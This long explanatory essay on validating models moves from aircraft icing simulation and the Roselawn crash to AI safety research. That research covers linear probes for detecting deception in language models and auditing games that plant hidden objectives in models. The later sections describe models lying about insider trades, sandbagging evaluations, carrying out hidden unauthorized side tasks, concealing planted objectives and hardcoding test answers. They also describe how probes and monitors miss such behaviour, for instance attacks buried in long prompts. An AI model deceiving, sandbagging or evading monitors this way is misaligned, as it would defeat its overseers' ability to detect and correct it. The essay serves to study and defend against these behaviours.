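On swept wings, NASA's newer code, GlennICE, predicted rime shapes at some temperatures that should have produced glaze. NASA traced this to a correction that has no effect where the air comes to a stop, as it does at the front of an unswept wing. On a swept wing the air there keeps moving along the span, so the correction applied where it should not have. This kind of error could be dangerous because the code might leave out the horns.

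Older codes have trouble with swept wings too. The icinganalysis website's *Swept Airfoil Cases in IceVal* reports that, for unswept wings, the cross-sectional area of ice predicted by LEWICE differs from tests by 18% on average. For swept wings, the predicted area is visibly too small. Engineers often compensate by assuming a lower ice density, so the same mass takes up more room. Wong, Papadakis and colleagues (2011), in *Comparison of Experimental and Computational Ice Shapes for a Swept Wing Model*, found that the computed ice generally had horns further apart than the real ice and grew less in the direction of the airflow. The wider spacing may be an error on the safe side, but an engineer would have to test that.

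AIAA scheduled a third workshop for September 21 to 24, 2026, with two groups. One group's task is to verify and validate the codes, and the other's is to work out how to compare ice shapes. A computed shape can have the right mass but the wrong horns, and the field has no agreed way to score that.

### From the shape to the stall

NASA's tests of iced swept wings measured the effect of the ice without having to predict its shape. Researchers grew ice on three full-size sections of the leading edge in an icing tunnel and scanned it. They joined the scans into one shape for the whole wing, printed it at a smaller scale, and attached it to a model in an ordinary wind tunnel. They also made a smooth version that followed the outermost outline of the ice but left out the scallops. Codes such as LEWICE3D produce similar shapes because they calculate the ice in separate strips along the wing.

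The detailed ice reduced lift more than the smooth version did, especially at high angles of attack. This conflicts with the reasoning behind the usual procedure, that a shape drawn around the outermost ice should be the more severe one. Adding grit scaled from the FAA's 3 mm default to the smooth ice narrowed the difference above about 15 degrees but did not remove it. The comparison covers only one ice shape, but it is a good reason to check a simplified shape against natural ice.

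Craig Penner and colleagues used a WMLES code to compute only the airflow around the scanned shapes. The errors below are for an angle of attack of about 8.4 degrees.

| Ice shape in the simulation | Mesh cells (millions) | Lift error | Drag error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 97 | +1.1% | +7.7% |
| Smooth | 90 | +4.7% | −27.8% |
| Smooth | 470 | +2.4% | −3.0% |
| Smooth, with modeled roughness | 90 | −0.7% | −1.1% |

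The more complicated ice was easier to simulate because its bumps quickly made the flow turbulent, as in the experiment. On the smooth ice, the simulated flow stayed laminar for too long unless the mesh was extremely fine. The roughness model solved this with about one-thirtieth of the computation that the finest mesh needed. However, the team tried several roughness values and chose the one that best matched the measured pressures, so this was not a blind prediction. The measured loads also had uncertainties of up to about 9% at one angle, larger than most of the lift errors.

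To find the lift lost to ice, an engineer subtracts the iced result from the clean one. Errors largely cancelled in the radome comparison, but not in this one. Near 11.5 degrees, the simulation underestimated the clean wing's lift by 0.030 and the roughened iced wing's lift by only 0.007. It therefore predicted a loss about 15% smaller than measured, even though each lift value was within about 3% of the measured value.

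If the engineer also has to predict the ice shape, that prediction adds its own error. Suppose plausible ice shapes reduce the example airplane's maximum lift by 10% to 30%. The stall speed with ice then lies between 119 and 135 knots. An error of 5% either way in the calculated maximum lift widens the range to between 116 and 139 knots. These percentages are illustrative, but they show that even a perfect flow simulation could leave most of the uncertainty. Flying with artificial ice removes the error in the stall calculation, but not the error in the ice shape.

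Icing research on wings with slats and flaps is mostly at the stage of collecting data. *NASA Icing Update* (Broeren, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that NASA and Boeing used LEWICE3D to design ice shapes for the high-lift Common Research Model and tested them on a small model in spring 2024. They were also planning a workshop on predicting maximum lift with ice, for the same community that predicts it for clean wings. Coleman and colleagues report that in 2025, participants in NASA's review of high-lift simulation suggested icing as one way to extend the agency's challenge.

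Researchers have also continued to study simpler wings. *A numerical investigation of sweep effects on turbulent flow over iced wings* (2025) examines the effect of sweep, and *Numerical Investigation of Discontinuous Ice Effects on Swept Wings* (2025) examines ice with gaps along the span. Neither topic includes slats or flaps.

### Roselawn

On October 31, 1994, American Eagle Flight 4184, bound for Chicago, had been circling near Roselawn, Indiana, for more than half an hour in cloud that contained supercooled drizzle and rain. The airplane was an ATR 72, a twin-engine turboprop with inflatable rubber boots along the front of the wings to break off ice. As it descended, the crew retracted the flaps, which raised the angle of attack. The ailerons suddenly deflected by themselves, the autopilot disconnected, and the airplane rolled out of control. All 68 people aboard died.

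The NTSB concluded that a ridge of ice had formed behind the boots, where the airplane had no ice protection. Large drops strike farther back than small ones, and their water can run back before it freezes. The airflow separated behind the ridge and changed the pressure on the ailerons. No hydraulic system held the ATR 72's ailerons in place, so the air could move them.

The airplane was certified for flight in icing, but only in the conditions of Appendix C, which stop at a median droplet diameter of 50 µm. Many of the drops near Roselawn were probably several times larger. A drop 200 µm across has 64 times the mass of one 50 µm across, so it behaves very differently near a wing. Even perfect simulations and flight tests of every cloud in Appendix C would not have revealed the ridge, because both were limited to the range of conditions that regulators had chosen.

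Before the accident, ATR airplanes in airline service had already rolled unexpectedly in freezing rain and similar conditions. The NTSB blamed the manufacturer for not giving operators enough information about these incidents, and also criticized the French authorities' oversight and the FAA's icing requirements. The French investigators disputed much of this and put more blame on the crew and air traffic control. After the accident, tests behind a tanker airplane used large drops to reproduce a ridge of ice, and ATR extended the boots further back.

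### The larger drops of Appendix O

The FAA took 20 years to add such conditions to the rules for new airliners. *Airplane and Engine Certification Requirements in Supercooled Large Drop … Icing Conditions*, published in November 2014, created Appendix O and § 25.1420. Appendix O covers freezing drizzle, with drops up to 500 µm across, and freezing rain, with larger drops. In the United States, § 25.1420 applies to airplanes that have a maximum takeoff weight below 60,000 pounds or reversible flight controls, like the ATR's, in which air pushing on the control surfaces can move the pilot's controls.

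The manufacturer can show that the airplane is safe in all Appendix O icing conditions, that it is safe in a defined part of them, or that the crew can detect the large drops and leave safely. For the last option, the manufacturer must still work out how much ice the airplane will collect before the crew notices the drops and while it flies out of the cloud.

Section 25.1420 again requires an analysis, but it is more flexible about the tests. The manufacturer must verify the analysis by one or more methods, such as laboratory tests, artificial ice or flights in natural icing. It does not always have to find natural freezing drizzle or rain, which are rare and dangerous. The FAA's *Compliance of Transport Category Airplanes with Certification Requirements* (2014) describes an acceptable way to show compliance. EASA also allows a manufacturer to compare a new design with earlier airplanes that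 have a good safety record in icing, and a manufacturer that does so may not need tests.

The rule therefore relies more on analysis where the codes are less accurate. Large drops can deform, break up or splash, and most teams at the first workshop did not report modeling these effects. At one point on a swept tail, the spread between the codes' collection efficiencies grew from 0.059 with 21 µm drops to 0.160 with 92 µm drops. On the flap of another model, the codes underestimated the collection efficiency for large drops by about 0.2.

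Clouds with the same median drop size can also leave different amounts of ice. Laurendeau and colleagues describe a pair of icing-tunnel tests in which both clouds had a median drop diameter of 21.5 µm and the same water content, but one had a single cluster of drop sizes and the other had two. The cloud with two clusters left 21% more ice on the wing. An engineer who simulated only the median size would have predicted the same ice for both.

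More measurements of the aerodynamic effect are becoming available. *ICED-CRM Testing Successfully Completed Through International Collaboration*, from the British wind-tunnel organization NWTF, describes tests of ice shapes for both appendices on the high-lift Common Research Model. Airbus, Boeing, NASA and Cranfield University took part, and the NWTF calls the results the first data at high Reynolds number on simulated Appendix O ice. CFD teams will be able to compare their lift predictions with these measurements, but the tests cannot show whether real freezing drizzle would produce the same ice shapes.

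## Detecting deception by reading a model's activations

In the aviation cases, engineers could check a calculation against something they knew how to measure, such as the lift on a wing or the weight of the ice. Researchers looking for deception in a language model have its exact activations, but they often can't establish whether a given answer was deceptive.

A black-box test may miss deception because a competent deceiver's answers resemble honest ones. If the model computes something different when it lies, though, its activations could reveal the lie even when its text does not. Researchers usually look for this difference with a linear probe.

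### How a linear probe works

A researcher collects responses labeled honest or deceptive and records the model's activations as it processes them. Each token's activations at one layer form a list, h, which has 7,168 entries in Kimi K3, a large open model from 2026. The probe multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = w·h + b

Suppose the list had only two entries, h = (2, −1), with weights w = (0.5, 1.5) and b = −0.2. The score would be 1.0 − 1.5 − 0.2 = −0.7. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts this into an estimated 33% probability of deception. Training adjusts w and b to fit these probabilities to the labels as closely as possible, and leaves the language model unchanged. To score a whole response, researchers usually average the scores of its tokens.

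The probabilities can be badly off on new kinds of text, so researchers also set a threshold. They run the probe on ordinary conversations, often from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests, and pick the score that only 1% of the responses exceed. The probe then flags any response that scores higher.

The detection rate is the share of deceptive responses the probe flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest responses it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a probe below 0.5 tends to score honest responses higher than deceptive ones.

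A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many lies when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents and found an AUROC of 0.979, but the probe detected only 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a 2% false-alarm rate and 18.9% at 1%. A probe can reach a high AUROC by scoring lies above most honest responses, but to detect them at a strict threshold it must score them above nearly all honest responses. The test also used activations from a different model as it processed transcripts written by Gemini, so the probe had no access to information that was in Gemini's activations but not in the transcripts.

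### The 2025 result

The best-known study is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues, who worked with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), by Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, describes the training method. The researchers instruct the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then insert the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. They remove the last few tokens, so that the text stops at a point like "The blue whale is the", before it becomes true or false. Only the instruction differs within each pair, which is meant to teach the probe to recognize an intention to deceive, whatever the subject.

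Goldowsky-Dill's team then tested the probe in scenarios that gave the model a reason to deceive. In one, the model plays a trading bot that acts on an insider tip and has to explain the trade to its boss. In another, it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. Although the probe was trained on statements about simple facts, such as facts about whales, its AUROC was above 0.96, and the team reported detecting at least 96% of the deceptive responses with a 1% false alarm rate.

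The published detection rate was probably too high. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and could match that rate only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges a response by its average token score. Setting the threshold on whole responses lowered detection to 73.2%.

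The probe also sometimes flagged completely honest responses, and averaging over tokens caused other errors. In later tests, probes of this type often flagged fiction and role-play, so they may partly detect departures from plain factual writing.

In an example from Natarajan and colleagues, a model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems on the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the standard probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe flags truthful answers when the role calls for a lie. A probe trained with instructions about overt lying correctly did not flag the same answer.

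### Other kinds of lies

When Natarajan and colleagues applied the standard recipe to Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model from Google, the AUROC ranged from 0.984 on one set of lies to 0.374 on another. The worst set came from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict facts they can otherwise state correctly. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of lie reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The information was therefore in the activations, but the standard probe did not use it. The machine-learning models of lift failed similarly on stalled wings after training only on attached flow.

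The wording of the training instructions accounted for about 71% of the variation among 2,000 probes. The standard wording had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative raised it to 0.721. Choosing the best wording for each set with hindsight raised it to 0.797. A company that knows what kind of deception it fears can choose wording to match, but the resulting probe may miss other kinds.

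*Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, contains 72,863 honest and lying responses from four open models, in seven sets. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), by Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, reports that the benchmark's instruction-trained probes did little better than chance on most of the sets at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers.

In the hardest set, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has been shown to know it. On Llama's responses, the benchmark's probe had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A similar probe at the middle layer ranked the responses well but flagged none of the lies at the benchmark's threshold.

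Many of the responses in this set are the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." For Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. A monitor given only the denial can't tell them apart, so internal evidence would be most useful here. Al Zami and colleagues compared activations on questions that a model can answer with activations on questions that nobody can answer, each followed by the same denial. The resulting measure separated the lies from the identical honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. With thresholds that allowed 1% false alarms on each set's own honest answers, none of the six detectors in their main comparison caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

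### Newer models and larger probes

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors of prompted lies on 31 open models, with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, and found that all four tended to work better on more capable models. The improvement did not carry over to models trained to hide an objective, on which the 2025 probe was barely better than chance.

The strongest results so far come from *Telling FIBS* (2026), by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at the research organization FAR.AI. They trained probes on about 153,000 conversations, which are far more varied than pairs of simple facts. They used both linear probes and larger ones that combine information from several layers and many tokens.

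In the main test, AI agents carried out ordinary tasks for a user. In half the runs, the agent's instructions included a hidden side task, such as an unauthorized bank transfer. After every step, the researchers asked the agent whether it had done anything the user had not requested. They wrote both answers, "No" and "Yes", themselves and compared the probe's scores for the two. The table shows the share of steps that each probe flagged after the side task began, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

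| Probe | Kimi K3 | Nemotron-3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over six layers | 16.4% | 45.6% |
| Small neural network, averaged over six layers | 30.5% | 39.2% |
| Axial (a small transformer across tokens and layers) | 61.2% | 29.9% |
| EFC (based on how activations vary together) | 64.5% | 29.1% |

On Kimi K3, the EFC probe did about as well as GPT-6.1 Sol, which read the agent's transcript and flagged 65.1% of the deceptive steps, and a probe needs much less computing. But the linear probe was the worst of the four on Kimi K3 and the best on Nemotron-3 Ultra, so it isn't clear which design to trust on the next model. The researchers also set each threshold on the honest steps of the same scenarios, which makes the results somewhat better than they would be in use. In a second environment, with a more specific question, the EFC probe did better, flagging 66% to 92% of the deceptive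 steps, depending on the model.

The comparison with text monitors also favors the probes because the monitors did not see the instructions to carry out the side task. The agent had read them, so its activations could reflect them. An agent that came up with its own plan to sabotage the work would have no such instructions in its context. Its plan might leave an equally clear trace in its activations, but we can't tell from this experiment.

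Another of their tests doesn't instruct models to lie. It uses models developed in China, which often give false answers about politically sensitive subjects but sometimes answer the same questions truthfully. On all but the smallest model tested, every probe separated the false answers from the truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. This is good evidence that probes can work on a habit that a model got from its developers rather than from experimenters. However, another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, labeled the answers, and the researchers kept only those it rated as clearly false or clearly truthful.

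### Why the labels are uncertain

All of these detection rates depend on someone having sorted the responses correctly. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025), by three researchers at Google DeepMind, argues that nobody yet has the examples needed to do this for the most worrying cases. Chughtai also co-wrote the 2025 probe study.

They are concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. A false statement alone does not establish this, because the model may be mistaken, for example about an event after its training ended, or may have learned a reflex. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators without any idea of what they believe, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice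 is probably closer to the opossum.

Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is lying. One MASK prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but surrounded it with descriptions of the agent's posture and expression, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. An actor who speaks false lines isn't lying to the audience, and the model may have been acting in the same sense. The same doubt applies to the insider-trading scenario from the 2025 study, where the model also plays an assigned character.

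A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to convince it otherwise. If Gemini then says it is Qwen, it may be wrong to label the statement a lie, because Gemini may now believe it, even though it would have said something different without the prompt.

Researchers have several ways to reduce these problems. Hollinsworth and colleagues ignore intent and look for knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. For training, they mostly use statements that contradict something earlier in the same conversation, so that a reader can check the labels, and they estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. This choice is sensible, but it leaves out deception by misleading true statements, and role-play remains a difficulty.

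Another approach is to label examples using the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. If the model writes that it intends to deceive the user, labeling the example as deceptive is fairly safe. But examples chosen this way contain only deception that a text monitor could have caught, so a detector's success on them is weak evidence that it can catch deception the model never puts into words.

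Even after training a model to lie, researchers still have to show that it believes the opposite of what it says. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of open models that had been trained to deceive or conceal something, and found limited evidence of such beliefs for most of them. Detectors may therefore perform poorly on these models partly because some responses are wrongly labeled as deceptive.

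Engineers have to validate a flow code for radomes against real shocks or separation, but researchers have no agreed example of strategic deception on which to test a probe. Smith and colleagues accept that probes trained on simpler lies might generalize to strategic deception, but object that nobody can currently check whether they do.

### Misuse probes for Gemini

Probes are already used to detect misuse, where the labels are much better than for deception. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that look for requests to help with cyberattacks. Cybersecurity experts can read such a request and judge whether it is an attack without knowing what the model believes. The researchers developed the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google has since used their findings to deploy misuse probes in public versions of Gemini.

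The simplest probe missed 13.7% of short attacks but 99.1% of attacks hidden in long prompts, which the researchers made by combining a harmful request with large amounts of computer code. The comparable harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

The likely reason is that the probe averages over all tokens. Suppose harmless tokens score −1 and an attack consists of 100 tokens that score 4 each. If the prompt also contains 100 harmless tokens, the average is 1.5, well above a threshold of zero. If the same attack is in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for a prompt with no attack.

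Using the highest scores instead of the average solves this problem, but a very long harmless prompt has so many tokens that a few may score high by chance. The researchers compromised by taking a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and then using the highest of those averages.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
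| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Chosen probe, highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The chosen probe achieved this after training only on shorter prompts. Training another design directly on long ones also worked, but raised the training cost 22-fold. The chosen probe still missed 26% of attacks in which the harmful purpose emerges over several turns of conversation, compared with 63% for the simple probe and 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A probe that does well on one kind of input therefore needs a separate test on every other kind it will be used on.

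The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model that reads the same prompt. In the best arrangement, the probe decides the clear cases and passes the unclear ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower error than either had alone, although the uncertainty was wide. When the researchers set the probe's threshold, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare compared with harmless requests.

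### When deception is rare

Deception may be rare too, and that changes what a good detection rate is worth. Suppose a model gives 1,000,000 responses, of which 100 are deceptive. A probe with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

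Fewer than 1% of the flagged responses are deceptive. A company that blocked them all, or accused the model of lying each time, would be wrong roughly 105 times for every time it was right.

The same probe is still useful for choosing which responses to review. To find 95 of the deceptive ones, a reviewer would have to read about 950,000 responses picked at random, but only about 10,000 if they start with the highest probe scores. A stronger AI model can do the first round instead, as with Gemini. This works only if the reviewer can confirm a lie. An unauthorized bank transfer shows up in the records, but a false "I do not know the answer" looks the same as a true one. Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible that current detectors could fill this kind of role, as one auditing tool among several. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend using probes to monitor risky models now, but warn that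 false alarms may be a problem in practice.

Certifying that a model is free of deception is much harder. Even counting the flags helps little. If all 1,000,000 responses were honest, the probe would flag about 10,000, give or take 100 by chance. The 100 deceptive responses raise the expected number by only 94, which is within that variation.

The probe does no better on a single important question, such as whether a model has a hidden goal, unless its detection rate is known. Say an auditor initially thinks the model's denial is equally likely to be honest or a lie, and the probe does not flag it. If the probe detects 95% of such lies, the chance of a lie falls from 50% to about 5%. If it detects 47%, the best rate Al Zami and colleagues found in their strict comparison, the chance falls only to 35%. Cooney and colleagues suggest that a safety argument might need at least 95% confidence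 that the model does not have the goal, and conclude that current detectors are far from supporting such claims.

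## Finding objectives planted in a model on purpose

Researchers can't properly check a deception probe without agreed examples of deception, but they can create cases where they know the answer. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden objective or habit, and investigators try to find it without being told what it is. Researchers call the altered model a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in place of people.

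When auditors examine an ordinary model, they can't tell what they missed. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* uses auditing games to try to solve this problem. Planting an objective in the model guarantees that there is something to find. Regulators similarly want a flow code for radomes to be tested on a shape that causes flow separation.

### The first game

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed the method in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had a hidden objective called reward-model sycophancy: doing whatever seems to earn high scores from reward models, the programs that score answers during training. They planted the objective using documents that described the behavior, then trained the model to conceal it.

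*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams with several techniques available looked for a planted objective without knowing what it was, and three found it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams identified the objective by inspecting features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool for reading activations. Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that needs no access to the model's internals. They had the model write the user's next message, because training it to conceal the objective may affect only what it writes as the assistant.

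Three successes in four attempts aren't enough to show which tool helped, and people who have learned the answer can't play again. Anthropic therefore repeated the game with AI agents, which can start fresh any number of times. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs, often failing because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to finding the objective. This is good evidence that interpretability tools help, but Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, and an outside auditor would rarely have the training data.

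### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single number in a model's activations rarely has a clear meaning, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network meant to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few parts, called features, that are easier to interpret.

From an activation x, the SAE calculates a value fᵢ for each feature, zero or positive, and then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each of length 1, in those amounts. Training adjusts the SAE to minimize

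‖x − (b + Σ fᵢdᵢ)‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where b is a constant list. The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second, the sparsity penalty, discourages the SAE from using many features at once, and λ sets how strongly.

Suppose x = (1.2, 1.6), b is zero, and the SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could rebuild x perfectly from the first two features, with values of 1.2 and 1.6, or from the third alone, with a value of 2. The values add up to 2.8 with two features and 2 with one, so the penalty favors the single feature. The penalty also makes the values slightly too small. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues tried to remove this bias with a modified design in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*.

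A person or another AI model then reads the text that activates each feature most strongly and gives the feature a label, such as "AI governance". Because nobody has to choose the features in advance, SAEs appeal to an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. A linear probe, by contrast, needs labeled examples of the property it should detect.

### Fifty-six models with secrets

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test, AuditBench. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviors. For example, one flatters every user, and another subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions.

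The researchers planted each behavior in two ways, with conversations that demonstrated it or with 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations that had found it. The models often admitted the behavior when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to. The weaker form of this training had the models imitate corrected answers, and the stronger form also penalized the original confessions.

The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one other tool. It made 16 attempts per model with each tool and could offer ten guesses per attempt, so the standard for success was fairly low.

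| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues raw text with no chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the investigator writes the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated behavior-testing tool | 30.9% |
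| Honesty steering: changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box techniques. They worked well only when a second AI model wrote diverse prompts for them, because the agent rarely used them effectively by itself.

There were five internal tools. Besides SAEs and honesty steering, the agent could use a second kind of steering, meant to draw out confessions. It could also use the logit lens, which shows what words the model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer, or an activation oracle, an AI model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

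| Behavior planted with | Training against confessions | Average change in success with an internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point either way |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The four groups are the same size, so the overall effect is close to zero. Much of this is due to honesty steering, which often made models admit to faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads. Judging by the published figures, the other four tools added about 3 points on average, compared with 16 to 22 for the best black-box tools.

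Internal tools helped with some behaviors. One model expressed skepticism about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In one version of this model, the agent found the behavior in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with an SAE, whose features pointed to AI governance. It succeeded in 14 attempts with an activation oracle, but in 15 with either text completion or prefilling with a helper model. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this behavior, but user sampling did, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated such users.

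In the online discussion of *AuditBench*, one reader called the results a "meaningful negative update" on this kind of interpretability for auditing. The reader had expected the opposite because the researchers had trained the models to resist questioning but had done nothing to hide the behavior from internal tools. Another reader agreed that the results count against current methods, but thought much better ones might exist. The agent may also have failed to use good evidence, so a more capable investigator might have done better. On a model that cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test answers, for example, the SAE showed features for competitive programming, but the agent asked only generic coding questions.

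An earlier experiment suggests why internal tools can do worse than plain questioning. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to keep secrets, such as a word that the model may hint at but never say. They report that internal tools helped, but that prefilling worked better when the auditor asked about the secret directly. Prefilling forces the model past its refusal, while the secret often does not appear in the activations because the model can refuse a direct question without using it.

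Black-box methods don't always work best. Sheshadri and colleagues cite *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

SAEs had already done poorly on more practical tasks. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which are also simpler and require less compute. Because of this and parallel work, the team made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

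Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, had a similar experience. SAEs at first seemed good at revealing misleading correlations and poor-quality datasets, but simple methods did about as well. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they admit that promising results repeatedly misled them until they looked for a strong baseline.

There is also evidence that SAEs often fail to find the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs themselves on artificial data built from known features, and they recovered only 9% of those features. Real activations may have a different structure, but the same test can't be run on them because nobody knows the correct features.

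The main reply is *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025). It argues that the negative results all come from tasks where the researcher names a concept in advance, such as harmful intent, and that SAEs have succeeded at finding concepts nobody had specified. The distinction is reasonable because, when a researcher has labeled examples of harmful prompts, a probe can learn directly from them, while an SAE must already have found a suitable feature without the labels.

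AuditBench is a fair test of this defense because the agent didn't know which behavior to look for. SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four types of model, despite their success on AI regulation. However, the SAE features came from only 50 generic prompts, and a behavior that those prompts don't trigger may not appear in the features.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested a related claim, that internal tools are useful for suggesting hypotheses even when nobody should trust them to confirm one. It used four published cases from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). A natural-language autoencoder is a newer tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. In one case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian, and the tool helped trace this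 to training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models only a description of the odd behavior and asked for five possible causes. In each of the four cases, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The tool had therefore found causes that a good guesser could have suggested without it. But the models were explaining behaviors someone had already noticed, and the researchers who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have influenced the wording. Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools that examine a model's internals could still help an auditor scan large numbers of conversations for something strange.

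### From planted to natural behavior

A planted behavior is useful for validation only if finding it resembles finding one that arose in ordinary training. Fine-tuning on a single narrow behavior seems to leave unusually clear traces. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compared models' weights before and after fine-tuning and found that the changes in behavior were concentrated in a few directions. Szablewski and colleagues cite work by Julian Minder and colleagues in which the average difference in activations was often enough to reveal the planted behavior, even on unrelated text.

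An investigator can use these traces by looking for anything out of place. If a model that hides a secret word has activations related to "moon" when nobody has mentioned the moon, "moon" is a good guess. Karvonen and colleagues point out that natural behaviors often don't stand out this way, because an ordinary feature of the prompt causes them.

Gemma 3 27B misread a short program whose function had parameters named max and min. It wrongly took max to be the largest possible result in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after researchers renamed the parameters a and b. Activations related to maximum and minimum would not look suspicious in the original version, since both words are in the prompt.

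The researchers collected many such behaviors and tested whether interpretability tools helped another model, Claude Opus 4.8, predict which edits to a prompt would change the behavior. Half of the edits had changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and the rest by no more than 15. Opus always saw the conversation, and in some runs it could also use an SAE, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder. On 1,294 edits for Gemma, none of the tools improved the predictions. The changes in AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, all within the margin of error, and a night of automated adjustments by Claude Fable 5 didn't help.

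The outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior. But when an edit changed the behavior, the natural-language autoencoder explicitly connected cause and effect only 0.6% of the time.

This is the most direct evidence against assuming that success on planted cases carries over to natural ones. However, the task in this test was to explain a visible behavior, whereas the task in an auditing game is to find something hidden. A real hidden objective that influenced many conversations might still leave an anomaly for the tools to find.

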